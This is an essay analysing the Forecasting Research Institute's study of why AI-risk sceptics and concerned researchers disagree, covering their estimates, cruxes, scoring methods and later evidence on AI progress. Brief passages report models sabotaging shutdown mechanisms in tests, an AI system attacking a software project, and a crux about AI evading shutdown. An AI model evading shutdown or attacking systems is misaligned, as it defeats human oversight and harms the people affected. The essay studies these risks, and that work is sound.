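If people disagree about AI risk because they are discussing different claims, reading and answering each other's arguments should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. In 2022 it held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) spent several months trying to persuade each other. The median expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Scott Alexander objected that many participants had hardly met the arguments before. He thought a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

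The institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested whether the disagreement lasted because the two sides did not understand each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or differed about matters beyond AI. Rosenberg and Karger published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

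### Eight weeks of argument

The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to put the chance above 10 per cent. It began its search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

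The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, both had to summarise the other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators led most of the calls and intervened on the forum when the discussion became combative.

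The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable set of readings and sessions arguing against alarm, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned people would.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
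|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two sides' medians shrank by about a fifth, but little of that came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said that since GPT-4 came out, governments and the public had been taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One better understood how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their mean fell slightly even though their median rose.

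There was no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so it is unclear exactly how much the debate contributed. The choice of participants also made large changes unlikely. The sceptics had finished an earlier persuasion tournament with estimates below 1 per cent, and many of the concerned group worked on AI safety. People who have not made up their minds might respond quite differently.

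### Whether they understood each other

At the end, participants listed what they considered the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, that theory deserves little weight without real examples, and that people would probably keep AI under control. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when they summarised the sceptics' arguments.

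The sceptics described the concerned group's arguments equally well. They named instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the commercial pressure to be careless, all of which the concerned group had named too. They also included an argument that the concerned group itself emphasised much less, that such a terrible outcome calls for caution even if it is unlikely.

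These lists are strong evidence that this group of sceptics knew the argument. They are weaker evidence of deep understanding, because Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether their opponents had described them correctly. A stricter test would be to mix each side's real statements with imitations by the other side and see whether anyone could tell them apart. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

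### What counted as a catastrophe

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

This is much narrower than the permanent loss of power that Carlsmith and Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, which would not count in the study if billions of people went on living comfortably. The participant who moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover therefore lowered their figure without necessarily becoming less worried. The sceptics' point that killing everyone is hard was a good answer to the study's question, but it is not an objection to Carlsmith's argument. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study similarly complained that the focus on extinction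 was possibly misleading because extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely.

The definition explains only part of the gap. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the sceptics.

The two groups came much closer to agreeing on a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. Human misuse of AI was one of the possible causes.

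| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, which is why the sceptics' column adds up to more than 100. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a bad outcome a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics gave it 30 per cent.

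Both the outcome and the period changed here. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes before 2100, it was less than five times theirs, so the ratio fell sharply even without the longer period. But the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27 with the broader set, and fell to 10 only with the longer period. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to one outcome, a severe drop in well-being by 2100 caused by human misuse of AI (4 per cent compared with 2). The groups disagreed most about AI deliberately causing extinction by then, which the sceptics put at 0.02 per cent and the concerned group at 12 per cent.

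80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics saw "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". This is accurate, but readers who take "catastrophe" to mean extinction will think the sceptics conceded far more than they did. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets an even lower threshold for catastrophic harm, which includes a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such harm by 2030.

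Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned), but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 said "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group. These disagreements are about the fourth step of the AI risk argument, where AI overcomes human opposition. The groups also disagreed about the second step, since the sceptics saw no compelling reason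 to think AI was more likely to have dangerous goals than other goals.

Some sceptics were concerned despite their low estimates of the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. An event can fail as a crux because it would change nobody's mind, or because everyone is already sure whether it will happen.

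Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Their figures fit a standard measure of uncertainty:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the person's estimate of the risk. *H* is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 per cent.

In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20 per cent. She gives a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it does not, she will lower it to 15.7. Her uncertainty is now *H*(0.20) = 0.500. After she learns the answer, it will on average be 0.35 × *H*(0.28) + 0.65 × *H*(0.157) = 0.490. The crux removes only about 2 per cent of her uncertainty, even though it will move her estimate by several points either way, but that made it a relatively good one. When Rosenberg and colleagues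 took the best crux for each participant, the median share of uncertainty removed was 5.3 per cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

A crux can inform both sides without bringing them together, so a second score measures the expected change in the gap between two people. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases), are a typical pair:

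| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30.3 if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's odds to get a 22 per cent chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. They report a reduction of 5.35 per cent, slightly more than this calculation gives, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

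One of the best cruxes they found would close about a twentieth of the gap. Most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happens, not from the pair meeting in the middle. Several cruxes together might narrow it further, but participants did not estimate the risk for combinations of events.

The next table gives each group's median answers for five events. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent.

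| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
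| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The concerned group's figure stays at 25 per cent in the first row partly because its members disagreed. Some thought such a finding would mean danger was close, while others would be reassured that tests were good enough to reveal it.

Among the events due by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind by people like themselves. The sceptics would become more concerned if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all if alignment researchers became less worried. This need not be tribal, since someone who trusts superforecasters can reasonably assume that new evidence lies behind a change in their views. But some events would push the groups further apart. For example, if the alignment researchers do not change their minds, many in the concerned group will become more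 worried and the sceptics' views will stay the same.

The conditional estimates are less trustworthy than the formulas make them look. One crux was about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 per cent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 per cent when they spent about an hour on it. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the study because of the political response to AI.

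### What each side accepted as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups "often talk past each other", although each could state the other's case. The sceptics argued from past experience that the world tends to change slowly and that long chains of predicted events tend to break somewhere. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," Blake said on a call. The concerned group thought that past technologies were a poor guide to machines cleverer than people. They thought a better comparison was the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

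Both groups argued that an outcome is unlikely if it depends on many steps, but they applied this argument to different outcomes. If extinction needs five steps, each 80 per cent likely, its chance is about 33 per cent. If survival needs five such steps instead, the chance of extinction is about 67 per cent. Wesley, a concerned participant, said there were many ways the future could go and "very few of them leave humans alive".

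The sceptics could already explain instrumental convergence, but they gave little weight to a theoretical argument that nobody had tested, so a clearer explanation would not settle the disagreement. They wanted strong demonstrations. Four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals would not have changed either group's median. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce.

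### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but AI has already solved hundreds of open mathematical problems since the study. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did. By the groups' own figures, it should barely change the sceptics' estimate of the risk and slightly lower the concerned group's, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

The crux about dangerous abilities matters more. Models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in tests, and in July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. These incidents are relevant, but a "yes" requires evaluators to conclude that AI can do all three things outside a test. A "no" would narrow the gap most, but it cannot come before the end of 2030.

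There is better evidence about who has been right on the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

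Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he does report his own forecasting errors. He forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40 per cent on the same test for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was about 20 points too low.

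The results of the 2022 tournament suggest the same conclusion as Todd's scores. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years earlier than the experts had expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

This record weakens two of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI and that the world usually changes slowly. It weakens their other arguments much less, because an AI that arrives early may still lack any reason to kill people and find it hard to kill all of them. The sceptics already expected powerful AI within the century. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment so far, which fits the sceptics' view that society takes up new technology slowly.

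The absence of a catastrophe so far also does little to favour the sceptics, because the concerned group did not expect one this early either. Suppose, for illustration, that the concerned view implies a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the sceptical view almost none. Someone who gave each view a 50 per cent chance of being right should still give the concerned view 49.5 per cent if 2030 passes safely. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, so it is unclear how far success over that span carries over to forecasts about 2100.

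### Which version machine-learning researchers will read

People in the 2023 study spent weeks on the arguments. Most researchers will spend an hour at most, so the version they read matters. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers, drawn at random from authors at three leading conferences, to rate eight short introductions on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

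The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, ranked first. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. Ajeya Cotra's *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* was second from last, and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI was last. Several researchers disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people who build AI.

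The version of the argument with the most carefully stated premises therefore did worst with this audience. Carlsmith's premises make his argument easier for a philosopher to criticise, but many machine-learning researchers seem to want evidence that a premise is true before they care how it fits with the others. If they mostly read the technical introductions, they will object to claims about current systems and how those systems might develop. Those objections may be good and still not address Carlsmith's argument.

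Gates and Burns conclude that researchers prefer technical pieces by other researchers, but their ranking has exceptions. Cotra's essay did badly even though it is about deep learning, and a piece by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, did well. One reader suggested that the most popular pieces were less insistent about existential risk and the two least popular were the most direct about it, so the researchers may have been reacting to the conclusion rather than the style. Ngo and colleagues' paper argues for the same danger in technical terms and would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but it was not among the eight pieces.

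The ratings also don't measure persuasion. A researcher can like an essay because it says nothing they disagree with, and Gates and Burns did not ask how much each piece had changed anyone's view of the risk. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, which could have affected the scores.

To find out which version of the argument persuades people, researchers would have to assign versions at random, include an unrelated text for comparison, and ask about the same risk before reading, just after and some months later. Field assigned texts at random but had only about 22 readers for each. Hoes and Gilardi had thousands of participants but tested headlines, not arguments. An experiment should also record what people do, such as whether they change research topic or give away part of their fee, because people can revise a stated probability without giving anything up.
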